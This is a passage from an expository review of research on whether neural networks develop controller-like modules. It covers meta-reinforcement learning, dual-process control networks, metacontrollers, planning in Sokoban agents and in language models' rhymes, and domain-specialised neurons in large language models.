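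The inputs also had to be separable. When the two digits were usually the same, recognising one provided most of the information about the other, and the modules did not specialise. They specialised more when they received letters from two different sets, because learning one set helped less with recognising the other.

Specialisation could also change within a single trial. When many links connected the modules, specialisation dropped as soon as they began to communicate. If only one digit had appeared, the module that had not yet received its own input began to represent the other module's digit. A single ablation could therefore mislead researchers about what a module does at other times.

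Resource limits can encourage specialisation, but networks can also specialise without them. Driscoll and colleagues found modular clusters even in large networks without restricted wiring. The tasks may explain the different results. Their networks had to learn many overlapping tasks, whereas the networks above had one task made of two similar parts. Both modules also do much the same job, recognising digits, so there is less reason to keep them apart.

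None of the modules met the four criteria for a controller. Béna and Goodman had fixed the modules' locations in advance, and each module served only one overall task. They used ablations to test which digit a module handled, but not whether goal-directed behaviour depended on the module more than routine behaviour did.

The version of the network whose modules had separate outputs did develop an unequal division of labour. It used the answer of whichever module produced the larger value, and often one module ended up making all the decisions while the other supplied context. The training method may have encouraged this, because only the winning module learned directly from the error. The other learned only through the links between them, so a small early advantage could have grown. The leading module was central in that it determined the final answer, but the researchers did not report that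 it changed how the other module processed its digit.

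## Reinforcement-learning agents that learned a controller

The rule input in Driscoll and colleagues' experiments always indicated which task the network was doing. An agent that learns from reward often has no such signal and has to work out from the results of its actions which actions are currently rewarded. This could make a network more likely to develop a part that keeps track of the goal.

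### Learning with frozen weights

The brain seems to have two systems for learning from reward. In one, dopamine changes the strength of connections. In the other, the activity of neurons in the prefrontal cortex tracks recent choices and rewards and updates the value of each option. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) propose in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* that the first system creates the second. Over many related tasks, dopamine adjusts the connections of the prefrontal network until the network can learn a new task through its activity, without further changes to its connections. They call this meta-reinforcement learning because one learning procedure produces another.

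The model was a recurrent network, with 48 units in most experiments. At each step it received an observation, its previous action and the reward that followed. It then produced its next action and an estimate of future reward.

The simplest test was the two-armed bandit, a choice between two levers that pay out with different, unknown probabilities. The researchers trained the network on a long series of these problems, with new probabilities each time. Then they froze its weights and tested it on more of them. The network tried both levers and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms for the problem. Since its weights could no longer change, it must have been learning through changes in its activity.

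A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose that one lever always pays 75% of the time and the other 25%, and the player only has to find out which is which. A single unit could keep a tally h:

h ← h + c · r

Here c is 1 for the left lever and −1 for the right, while r is 1 after a reward and −1 after no reward. The better lever pays three times as often as the worse one, and the worse one fails three times as often. Each point on the tally therefore triples the odds that the left lever is better:

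chance that left is better = 3ʰ / (1 + 3ʰ)

| Trial | Lever | Reward | h afterwards | Chance that left is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | No | −1 | 25% |
| 2 | Right | Yes | −2 | 10% |
| 3 | Right | Yes | −3 | 4% |
| 4 | Right | No | −2 | 10% |
| 5 | Right | Yes | −3 | 4% |

The weights and the update rule stay fixed throughout, and only h changes. After the first trial, the player should switch to the right lever without having tried it, because one lever's failure is evidence for the other. If the two probabilities were unrelated, this inference would be wrong, and the player would need a separate tally for each lever. Wang and colleagues found that a network trained on levers whose probabilities added up to 1 identified the better lever faster than a network trained on unrelated levers. The first network had learned a procedure that used this relationship, which all its training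 problems shared.

### Comparisons with animals and people

The researchers then trained networks on six tasks from earlier experiments and tested them, again with frozen weights.

| Task | Animals or people | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two targets whose payoffs change | Monkeys chose each target in proportion to its yield, and prefrontal neurons encoded the last choice, the last reward and the current value | It chose in the same way, and its units encoded the same variables |
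| Choose while payoffs alternate between stable and volatile periods | People learned faster in volatile periods | It did too, and about 37% of its units tracked the volatility |
| Look at a target while the rewarded side occasionally reverses | After one target changed value, monkeys' dopamine response to the other changed at once | Its prediction errors showed the same pattern |
| Two-step task (explained below) | Rats and people took the structure of the task into account | It did too |
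| Find the rewarded object in a new pair every six trials | After long practice, monkeys needed only one trial to learn which it was | The successful networks also needed only one |
| Choose between a safe and a risky lever while researchers block or trigger dopamine | Rats' preferences shifted | A change to its prediction-error input had a similar effect |

In the two-step task, one button usually leads to room 1 and the other usually leads to room 2. Suppose a player presses the first button, ends up in room 2 by chance and gets a reward there. A learner that only strengthens rewarded actions will press the first button again, while one that uses the structure of the task will press the second, because it leads to room 2 more often. The trained network behaved like the learner that uses the task's structure, although the algorithm that set its weights only strengthens rewarded actions.

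Wang and colleagues looked for similar patterns, not an exact match to the data. In the task with new objects, the results come from the 14 of 50 networks that reached the highest performance. Meta-reinforcement learning can therefore reproduce the monkeys' behavior, but training did not reliably produce that behavior on this task.

Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues tested the theory in mice in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (2023). The orbitofrontal cortex is the part of the prefrontal cortex above the eyes. According to the review *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), they found that learning from one session to the next depended on changes to its connections, while learning within a session depended on its recurrent activity. The theory predicts both results.

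### What meta-reinforcement learning requires

Wang and colleagues identify three conditions that together produce the effect:

- The network is recurrent, so its activity can carry information from one trial to the next.
- Its input includes recent actions and rewards, or something that reliably accompanies a reward, such as the taste of juice.
- Training covers a series of different but related tasks.

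None of these conditions requires a separate controller. The model represents the prefrontal cortex and connected parts of the basal ganglia and thalamus as one fully connected network without distinct regions. The researchers assumed that this network represented the prefrontal system, so they did not find a control module within a larger network. The network also had no other processes to direct, apart from an image-processing network in the task with new objects. The researchers trained it separately for each task, so the results do not show that one trained network could perform all six.

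*Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* comes closer to meeting the selection criterion. It describes an agent of the same general kind that learns which computation to carry out next. The agent reproduced a pattern seen in the orbitofrontal cortex of macaques, where activity alternated between representing the values of two pictures while the animal chose between them. But the agent's recurrent activity also stores and updates the beliefs it uses to make the selection, so control and memory are not in separate parts of the agent.

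A language model can meet the first condition without recurrence, because earlier text stays in its context window. It might therefore learn a new task within a conversation without a central control module.

### A habit network and a control network

In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2023), Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues started with two networks instead of one. They wanted to explain why people seem to have both simple habits and a more demanding form of control that can override them. A peer-reviewed version appeared in 2024 as *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*.

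Their explanation is based on compression. "She takes the bus to work, except on Fridays, when she cycles" is shorter than a list of every journey. It consists of a simple rule and an exception. The minimum description length principle favours the account of some data for which the rule and the exceptions together take up the least space. Moskovitz and colleagues applied this to an agent's own behaviour. A default network supplies the simple rule, and a control network departs from it where necessary. Training tries to maximise

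E[R] − λ · [L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)]

π is the control network's policy, meaning the probability it gives to each action in each situation, and π₀ is the default network's policy. The terms are:

- E[R], the reward the agent can expect when it acts on π.
- L(π₀), the complexity of the default network. Training adds random noise to this network's weights and favours weights that tolerate a lot of it. A weight that works anywhere between 0.5 and 1 takes less information to specify than one that has to be 0.731.
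- L(π | π₀), the cost of departing from the default.
- λ, which sets how much the two costs matter compared with reward. (The working version gives each cost its own weight.)

The cost of departing in a given situation is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

cost = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a) / π₀(a))

The sum covers all the available actions a. Suppose the default network turns left with a probability of 0.9, but the current goal is on the right and reaching it earns a reward of 1. If the control network copies the default, its expected reward is 0.1. If it turns right with a probability of 0.9, its expected reward is 0.9, and the penalty is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. The researchers usually gave this penalty a weight of 0.1, so the agent gains 0.8 in expected reward and loses 0.18 to the penalty. If the reward were only 0.2, the agent would gain 0.16 and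 still lose 0.18, so departing this far from the default would not be worthwhile.

The control network learns from reward, and the default network learns to imitate the control network. Because the default network is penalised for complexity, it mostly picks up frequent behaviour. The penalty also seems to help with new goals. In a grid of four rooms, the agent trained on goals in alternating squares, like one colour of a chessboard, and then had to reach goals in the other squares. It found a shortest route to a new goal sooner than an agent without the penalty.

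### Removing the control network

The test most like a study of frontal damage also took place in the grid. A cue marked the goal, which was the top left corner in 90% of episodes and the bottom right corner in the other 10%. After training, the agent could reach either goal from anywhere. The default network had learned to ignore the cue. When the researchers removed the control network, the agent also ignored the cue and always went to the top left.

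Among the small networks, this is the closest match to the effects of frontal damage. Moskovitz and colleagues compare it with the case of a person with prefrontal damage who had trouble reaching new destinations and often went to familiar ones instead. But that person did better with frequent reminders of the goal, whereas the agent received the cue at every step and still failed because the remaining network did not use it. The person seems to have had difficulty keeping the goal in mind, which the agent never had to do.

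Unlike many patients with frontal damage, the agent had probably also lost a skill. A network that ignores the cue cannot produce a different route for each goal, so the route to the rare goal must have depended on the control network.

Other simulations produced a similar division of labour:

- In the Stroop task, the default network read the word regardless of the instruction. The two networks disagreed most when the agent had to name the colour of a conflicting word, and these were also its slowest responses.
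- Given a choice, the agent preferred blocks of the Stroop task with fewer conflicts, as people do. The cost of departing from the default explains this preference.
- The longer a lever had paid out, the longer the agent went on pressing it after the rewards stopped. Removing the default network weakened this effect, much as damage to a part of the basal ganglia linked to habits makes rats less inflexible.
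- In a task that required combining several clues, the default network relied mainly on one. When the researchers lowered the cost of departing from it, the control network weighed the clues more evenly.

The two-step task gave a less clear result. A simple habit can look like planning if the chance of each button leading to a given room never changes, so the researchers sometimes switched the buttons and signalled the change. With one choice of settings, the control network used the structure of the task and the default network mostly repeated rewarded actions. This division required a complexity penalty 100 times as strong as usual. Across most of the settings they tried, the two kinds of behaviour were mixed, as they often are in people.

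### How much the two-network design decided

Both networks had the same number of units, the same pattern of connections and the same inputs, and they trained at the same time. Even so, the design determined much of the outcome. The agent had two networks from the start. Only the control network learned directly from reward and chose the agent's actions, and only the other network had to be simple. If either network came to follow the rare cue, it would almost certainly be the control network.

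Training did determine which inputs the default network ignored: the goal cue in the grid, and both the instruction and the ink colour in the Stroop task. In earlier systems with a learned default, designers had withheld some of the inputs from it by hand.

The researchers therefore built in the control network's location, but the agent largely meets the selective damage criterion, because removing this network eliminated the response to the goal and spared the most frequent behaviour. The evidence for selection is weaker. The control network computes a complete policy of its own, which replaces the default network's output, whereas in Miller and Cohen's theory the prefrontal cortex strengthens one of several processes elsewhere in the brain. It is also uncertain whether one control network can handle several kinds of task, because the researchers trained a new agent for each kind.

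A harder test would start with one large network, apply the same penalty to all of it, and see whether it divided into a habitual part and a controlling part. The existing simulations show that such a division can be useful, but because they started with two networks, they don't show that it would arise in one.

### Controllers that steer a residual stream

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google (2025) added a controller to a network that had already finished its first training. They used models that predict a sequence one step at a time, as language models do, but the sequences recorded movements instead of text. In one environment, an agent crossed a grid of 49 squares and had to step on coloured squares in a certain order. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot did much the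 same by moving its eight joints.

The base model learned to predict the next action of expert agents, without being told their goals. The researchers could nevertheless read the expert's current sub-goal from the grid model's residual stream, and more accurately as the evidence from its movements built up. To find out whether they could also change the sub-goal, they trained a matrix U for each one and used it to alter the stream e:

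e ← e + U · e

Suppose e contains only two numbers, 2 for "towards blue" and 3 for "towards red". A matrix that doubles the first and sets the second to zero changes (2, 3) into (4, 0), and the model heads for blue. In the experiments, applying the right matrices in the right order was enough for the model to complete longer tasks than any in the training data. The matrices worked best near the middle of the model, although the sub-goal remained readable up to the last layer.

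At this stage the researchers still chose the matrix by hand. They then trained a second network, the metacontroller, to produce the matrices itself. At each step it generates a code for a possible new matrix, and a gate β determines how far this replaces the current code z:

z ← β · z_new + (1 − β) · z_old

The model continues with the same sub-goal when the gate, β, is 0 and switches when it is 1. β could take any value in between, but after training it stayed close to 0 most of the time and rose to about 1 when the expert moved on to its next sub-goal. Nobody had labelled these moments in the data or penalised extra switches.

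### Finding a new sequence of goals

The final test on the grid required the agent to visit twelve colours in order. During training, the experts had always visited colours in four fixed pairs, so the test was six pairs in a row, and none of the moves from one pair to the next had occurred in the training data. The agent received a reward only after completing the whole sequence, and one wrong colour ended the attempt.

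The base model succeeded about once in a million attempts, so ordinary reinforcement learning, which varies individual actions, had almost no successes to learn from and did not learn the task within a million episodes. Kobayashi and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to choose the metacontroller's codes, and the agent reached a high success rate. Choosing codes makes the search much smaller, because a route of 40 moves in four directions has 4⁴⁰ possibilities, or about 10²⁴, while six choices among four pairs have 4⁶, or 4,096. A version that switched codes at every step also had some success at first but did not improve, so the gate was important.

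The metacontroller meets the selection criterion better than the control network in the two-network agent, because it changes what the base model does instead of replacing its output. The base model's weights stayed frozen, so removing the metacontroller restores the original model, which still produces familiar sequences of movements but almost never completes the new task. This resembles selective damage, although the design guarantees that the old behaviour survives. The metacontroller's breadth is limited, since every sub-goal was a place to reach.

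The researchers added the metacontroller, its gate and its connection to the middle of the base model by hand. While the metacontroller was learning from the recorded sequences, it also had access to the rest of each sequence, which made it easier to identify where the expert was heading. For reinforcement learning, the researchers replaced the part that used future steps with one that used only past steps. The base model provided skills and a representation of the sub-goal that a controller could use, but it did not develop a controller that could arrange sub-goals in a new order.

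Training the base model and the metacontroller together usually produced a gate that switched once at the start of a sequence and never again, and reinforcement learning then had almost no success. This fits the idea that the prefrontal cortex benefits from maturing late. But in the reinforcement-learning comparison, the jointly trained base model had also not been pretrained, so the failure may be due as much to the missing pretraining as to the changing weights. Kobayashi and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a language model, and they warn that its large advantage comes from small, controlled environments.

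## Networks that learned to plan ahead

Unlike Kobayashi and colleagues' network, an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban learned to plan without an added controller. Researchers have worked out in unusual detail how it does this, so it is a good case for checking whether planning happens in one part of a network.

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible to finish. The agent learned from reward alone. It earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, and lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. Its designers gave it no model of the rules and no search procedure.

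### A network laid out like the board

Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the agent's design in 2019. It has three recurrent layers with 32 channels each. A channel is a grid of numbers, one for each square of the board. To update a square, a layer mostly uses the numbers at that square and its eight neighbours. It applies the same small set of weights, called a kernel, at every square. Information therefore spreads about one square per update. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, so it performs nine updates in a row.

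This neighbour-to-neighbour arrangement has two exceptions. A shortcut passes a summary of each channel to the whole board, and a final part of the network combines the numbers from all the squares to choose a move.

### Evidence of a plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan using probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to predict something from a network's activity. Each probe received the 32 numbers for one square in one layer and predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. It did far better than a probe given only the board. Adding the activity of the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the activity for each square seems to represent that square's part of the plan. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes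 to targets.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a similar probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened.

A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues tried to change the plan. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. For comparison, they made changes of the same size with patterns from untrained probes.

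| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | With random patterns | Agent pushes a box the long way | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The levels were simple and the random results varied widely, but the difference is large enough to show that the agent uses the plan. On hard levels from the standard collection, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the direction of a box in 49.3% of attempts. The agent tended to resist pushes that would get a box stuck. The rate was 82.5% when only one of the three alternative directions had to work. After they stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

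Giving the agent six extra steps at the start, during which it sees the board but cannot move, also raised its success rate by 4.7%. Its planned routes became longer and more accurate over these steps. The extra steps helped most in levels where the agent would otherwise have pushed its first box too early.

Without extra time, the agent sometimes walks in a circle before touching a box, although each step reduces its reward. Giving it six thinking steps removed about 75% of this early circling. In another version of the training, which penalized standing still less than moving, the agent replaced much of the circling with standing still. So the circling seems to be mostly a way to gain time to compute.

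### How the plan grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the network's plan from its channels without using probes. A "push right" channel, for instance, is strongly active at squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 held part of a planned route for a box or the agent.

Suppose that a box stands on square 1 of a corridor and the target is square 6. The agent has to push the box right from each of squares 1 to 5. In a simplified version, the "push right" channel would fill up like this:

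| Operation | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | → | | | | → |
| 2 | → | → | | → | → |
| 3 | → | → | → | → | → |

Kernels that respond to boxes and targets start the route at both ends. Other kernels extend it by copying activity from each square to the next, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until the two parts meet. A third set copies activity from one direction's channel to another's, which lets the route turn corners. The kernels in this set have smaller weights, so the route continues straight where possible.

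Obstacles produce negative activity. The same kernels carry it back along the route and erase the squares that lead to a dead end. In one level, the plan grew backwards from the target into a dead end, retreated to a junction and took the other branch. When the researchers made the negative values at the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

Sometimes two routes are equally good. The channels for different directions inhibit each other at each square, so a slight lead grows. An invented rule shows the effect:

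new strength = 1.5 × own strength − 0.5 × rival's strength

If the "down" channel starts at 0.50 and the "right" channel at 0.45, they become 0.525 and 0.425, then 0.575 and 0.375, then 0.675 and 0.275. The gap doubles each time. When the researchers cut the connections between two such channels in the real network, both routes stayed active.

If two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, separate long-term channels store the later push until the first push is over. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed the same kinds of channels and kernels.

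The method also works on boards larger than those in training. With a simpler output part that could handle any board size, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 15 squares wide, but in larger levels the activity faded before the route was complete. Making the weights that maintain the plan a fifth stronger raised the limit to 25 squares. This suggests that the network learned a repeatable procedure rather than memorising routes.

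### Local planning with a central output

Most of this planning is local. Every square follows the same rules as its neighbours, and no square directs the others. Researchers can locate the planner only by listing its channels, which make up more than half of the recurrent layers and cover the whole board.

The 2025 study tested how much these channels matter by erasing what they had stored from the previous step, while letting the network recompute their activity from the current picture. Erasing the stored activity of the 59 route channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. The cut was 10.5% for the other 37 channels and 41.3% for a random 37 of the route channels. So planning depends mainly on the route channels, but the study did not also test a separate routine behaviour, which might have survived the damage.

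The network is more centralised where it turns the plan into a move. Four channels pick out the planned direction at the agent's own square, and four others spread that direction across the board for the output part to use. Changing these last four channels made the agent take a different move 99.7% of the time. But the channels are not a controller, because they only pass on a choice that the network has already made elsewhere.

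The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on a second and then returns to the first. The researchers could not explain what triggers these switches. If the network has anything like a controller, the mechanism behind them would be a good place to look for it.

The design favours local planning because each square exchanges information mainly with its neighbours. A network without a grid might organise its planning differently. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a second type of network that plays Sokoban, and in an agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

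### Whether researchers could exchange the agent's goal

Taufeeque and colleagues argue in their 2025 study that the agent proves that mesa-optimisers exist. It compares possible routes, and the activity along a route works somewhat like a score. This score differs from the training reward, which favoured short solutions because every step was penalised. In a specially built level, the researchers started the network with two partly planned routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both routes were two squares short of completion, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, it chose the shorter. The agent normally takes short routes because they connect sooner, and the network does not seem to represent their length.

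Hubinger and colleagues' definition of mesa-optimisation requires a search guided by an explicitly represented objective, and whether this network qualifies depends on how strictly one reads that definition. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues failed to find a value for each plan and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and select the best. The later study found that routes compete at individual squares, which is less than comparing complete solutions for all four boxes.

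The 2024 study included a test close to Wentworth's proposal to "retarget the search". A probe predicted which target the agent would fill next, and the researchers changed the network's activity so that the probe predicted a different one. This redirected the agent in 4.6% of cases, or 13.2% if they counted the most favourable alternative. When they tried to change a box's direction instead, the figures were 49.3% and 82.5%, so changing a box's route was much easier than changing its destination.

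This is only weak evidence that the network has no replaceable goal, because the probe was not very accurate. The 2025 study also showed that probes can underestimate how often changes to a plan work. Changes to the agent's own planned movements worked 20.7% of the time with a probe, but 53.2% of the time when the researchers changed the relevant channels directly.

Eight channels mostly mark the locations of targets and other objects. A better test would be to move a target in these channels without changing the board, although the network would receive the real target's location again at the next step. Even if this worked, it would only change where the agent takes a box. The broader goal of putting boxes on targets seems to be built into the kernels that start routes from boxes and from targets, so replacing that goal would require changing weights throughout the planner.

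### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a line of verse in advance or looks for a rhyme only at the end. They gave it a first line about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers used a second network to break the model's activity into features, patterns that each tend to stand for one recognisable thing. They traced which features had led to the word "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote about "a powerful habit" instead, so the planned word had also affected the words before it.

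They could also make the model end a line with a word that didn't rhyme. In 25 poems, they activated the features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. In the carrot couplet, a similar change at any other token had no effect.

The experiment showed where in the text the model has a plan, at the line break, but it did not identify a part of the network that makes plans of every kind. The researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model does not always plan.

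### Tests on other models and tasks

Later experiments give a mixed picture of how common this is. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Instead of searching for features, they calculated a change in activity from many first lines with two different rhymes:

change = 1.5 × (average activity for new rhyme − average activity for old rhyme)

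They added this at a single token near the end of the first line. In most models, the new rhyme then appeared about as often as the correct rhyme normally did. The rest of the line often changed too. For example, one model's line changed from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To test whether the earlier words prepared for the rhyme, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then let the model complete what was left. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance.

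Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, reached a less favourable conclusion about couplets. They tested Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters and could change the rhyme in about 40% of cases in the larger ones. But when they kept the change in place, the words the model wrote under its influence made the new rhyme no more likely than the original words did. The two results are compatible. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which could reveal any preparation in the second, whereas Hanna and Ameisen tested whether preparation helped a model that still had information about the rhyme.

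A model can also rhyme without storing a plan at the line break, because it can look back at the word it has to rhyme with. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from activity at the line break in three families of models, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on this activity when writing. As in Sokoban, a plan could be read from activity that the network did not necessarily use.

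### Whether one planner serves several tasks

Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether models plan ahead when choosing between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to anticipate "accountant" to write "an". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a".

Switching off the features for the planned word made successful models worse at writing "an" but hardly affected "a". This resembles selective damage, because "a" is much more common and acts like a habit the plan must override. But each set of features represents only one planned word, which is far too narrow for a controller.

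Maar and colleagues found that Gemma2 9B plans rhymes and answers to questions with circuits that have a similar shape but use different parts. A general planner would be expected to use the same parts for both. In four couplets, they copied the activity of two attention heads from a run with a changed rhyme into a normal run, which reproduced 59% to 93% of the rhyme change's effect on the next word. These heads contributed little when the model planned an answer to a question, where a different head seemed to matter most.

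Hanna and Ameisen likewise describe "piecemeal planning abilities" instead of a unified mechanism. This fits better with the view that planning consists of separately learned habits than with the view that one planner serves every task. The Sokoban agent isn't evidence for one view over the other, because it learned only one game.

Both studies looked at short plans in models much smaller than the largest ones, and both found that planning improved with size. The type of training may also matter. Hanna and Ameisen point out that pretraining always supplies the correct next word, so a model that writes "a" instead of "an" before "accountant" never has to continue from its mistake. In reinforcement learning, the model does have to continue from its mistakes, which may create more pressure to plan. A stronger test would be to remove the parts that plan rhymes from a large model after extensive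 reinforcement learning, and check whether its other plans get worse.

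## Specialised neurons in large language models

Planning experiments on language models have compared only a few kinds of task at a time. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, compared 46. They wanted to know whether tasks that depend on the same network in the human brain also depend on the same neurons in a language model. Their tasks came from four domains:

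- language (8 tasks), such as choosing between "stand" and "stands"
- formal reasoning (20 tasks), which covers arithmetic, logic and short computer programs
- physical reasoning (9 tasks), such as whether an object floats or sinks
- social reasoning (9 tasks), such as how someone feels after losing a competition

The researchers matched each domain to a human brain network, pairing formal reasoning with the multiple-demand network. If language models have a counterpart of that network, the formal reasoning tasks might reveal it. The researchers tested six openly available models from four families. The models had 24 to 123 billion parameters, and all were post-trained to follow instructions.

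### How attribution patching works

These models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million feed-forward neurons each, so switching them off one at a time would take far too long. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every neuron at once. It needs two versions of a problem that differ slightly and have different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". The model processes both, and the researchers calculate a score for each neuron:

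score = (z₁ − z₂) · ∂L/∂z

Here z₁ is the neuron's activity on the first version and z₂ is its activity on the second. L is the model's preference for the answer 101 over 102, and ∂L/∂z is how fast L changes as the neuron becomes more active. The score estimates how much L would fall if the neuron's activity changed from z₁ to z₂. The estimate can be wrong because it assumes the effect is proportional to the change in activity.

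The following neurons and numbers are invented.

| Neuron | Activity on 86 + 15 | Activity on 86 + 16 | ∂L/∂z | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours answers ending in 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Detects a 5 but doesn't affect the answer | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Signals that the task is addition | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0 |

For each task, Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the examples and kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest totals. This came to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons, depending on the model.

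### Four groups of neurons

The overlap between two tasks was the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one list. It averaged 12.9% for tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for tasks from different domains.

If each list had 2,000 neurons, these figures would mean that two tasks share about 460 neurons within a domain and about 120 across domains. Two random lists of that size from a model with two million neurons would share about two. Tasks from the same domain therefore share many more important neurons than tasks from different domains, but they still don't share most of them, so the domains are modules only in a loose sense.

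A clustering program, set to form four groups of tasks from the overlaps alone, came close to reproducing the four domains. Its agreement with them was 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Similar wording could explain part of this, since social problems mention people and physical problems mention objects, but clustering the tasks by prompt similarity instead gave an agreement of at most 0.39.

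The researchers then tested the neurons with ablations. They took the neurons that were important for one task, ran the model on a problem from a different task, and set those neurons to the values they would have had on a second version of that problem. Suppose the neurons come from an addition task and the model is given "666 / 18 =", whose second version is "486 / 18 =". If the neurons also matter for division, the model's answer should move from 37 towards 27.

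Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% when both tasks came from the same domain and 2.5% when they came from different domains. (The supplement lists slightly different averages over the six models, 23.5% and 2.7%.) The drop was larger for same-domain tasks in all six models.

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy loss within domain | Accuracy loss in other domains |
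|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4% | 0.5% |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between the last two columns was not statistically significant.

The large losses also depend on the kind of ablation, because this kind gives the neurons misleading values instead of removing their contribution. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, the researchers also set the neurons to their average activity. The loss within formal reasoning then fell from 32.9% to 8.0%, and the loss within physical reasoning fell from 14.9% to 1.8%. Losses were still largest within the neurons' own domain, but the models can evidently do without much of what these neurons contribute.

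In an informal demonstration, the researchers asked the same model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. After they switched off the 5% of neurons most important for language, its answer had correct physics but faulty grammar. Switching off the physical-reasoning neurons produced grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions.

### GPT-2 and the interference explanation

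The method might find four groups in any model because of how the researchers built the problems. To check this, they repeated the analysis on GPT-2, an early language model with only 124 million parameters. GPT-2 got both versions of a problem right 77% of the time in the language tasks, but only 3% of the time in formal reasoning, 5% in physical reasoning and 9% in social reasoning. Guessing would give 25%, and GPT-2 did worse than that on the reasoning tasks because it usually preferred the same answer for both versions.

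Its overlap within domains was 2.7 times its overlap across them, compared with at least 3.5 times in every large model. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6. Han and colleagues conclude that the four groups depend on a model's ability to do the tasks.

The GPT-2 result shows that the prompts alone don't produce the full pattern. But GPT-2 is hundreds of times smaller than most of the other models and was trained differently, so the comparison can't separate the effect of ability from the effects of size and training. If a model barely distinguishes the two versions of a problem, its scores may also be mostly noise, which would hide any groups it had. Comparing one model at different stages of its training would be a better test.

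Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation reduces interference in a language model, where saving energy can't explain why neurons specialise. Predicting the end of a detective novel can require logic, an understanding of motives and knowledge of a bullet's physics at the same time. If the same neurons represented all of these, the signals could get mixed up.

Interference can also occur during learning. When gradient descent improves one task, A, it changes the error on another task, B, by roughly

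change in error on B ≈ −η · (g_A · g_B)

where g_A and g_B list how each task's error depends on each weight, and η is the step size. Suppose there are two weights, with g_A = (2, 1) and g_B = (−1, 1). The product is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1, so learning A makes B worse. If A depends only on one weight and B only on the other, as in (2, 0) and (0, 1), the product is zero and learning A leaves B alone.

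The study shows that specialisation can develop without pressure to save energy, but the researchers didn't vary the amount of interference, so their explanation is still a hypothesis. That explanation also accounts for separate modules without requiring a controller, because two groups of neurons can avoid interfering with each other even if nothing directs them.

### Could the study have found a controller?

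The formal-reasoning neurons that Han and colleagues associate with the human multiple-demand network were not domain-general, unlike that network. Disturbing them caused an average loss of only 3.0% in other domains, whereas disturbing domain-general neurons should also have done a lot of damage to physical and social reasoning. They seem to specialise in arithmetic, logic and code.

The comparison with the brain is uncertain. Han and colleagues point out that nobody has directly tested many of their tasks against brain activity. None of the tasks required a model to override a strong habit, so the study did not test cognitive control.

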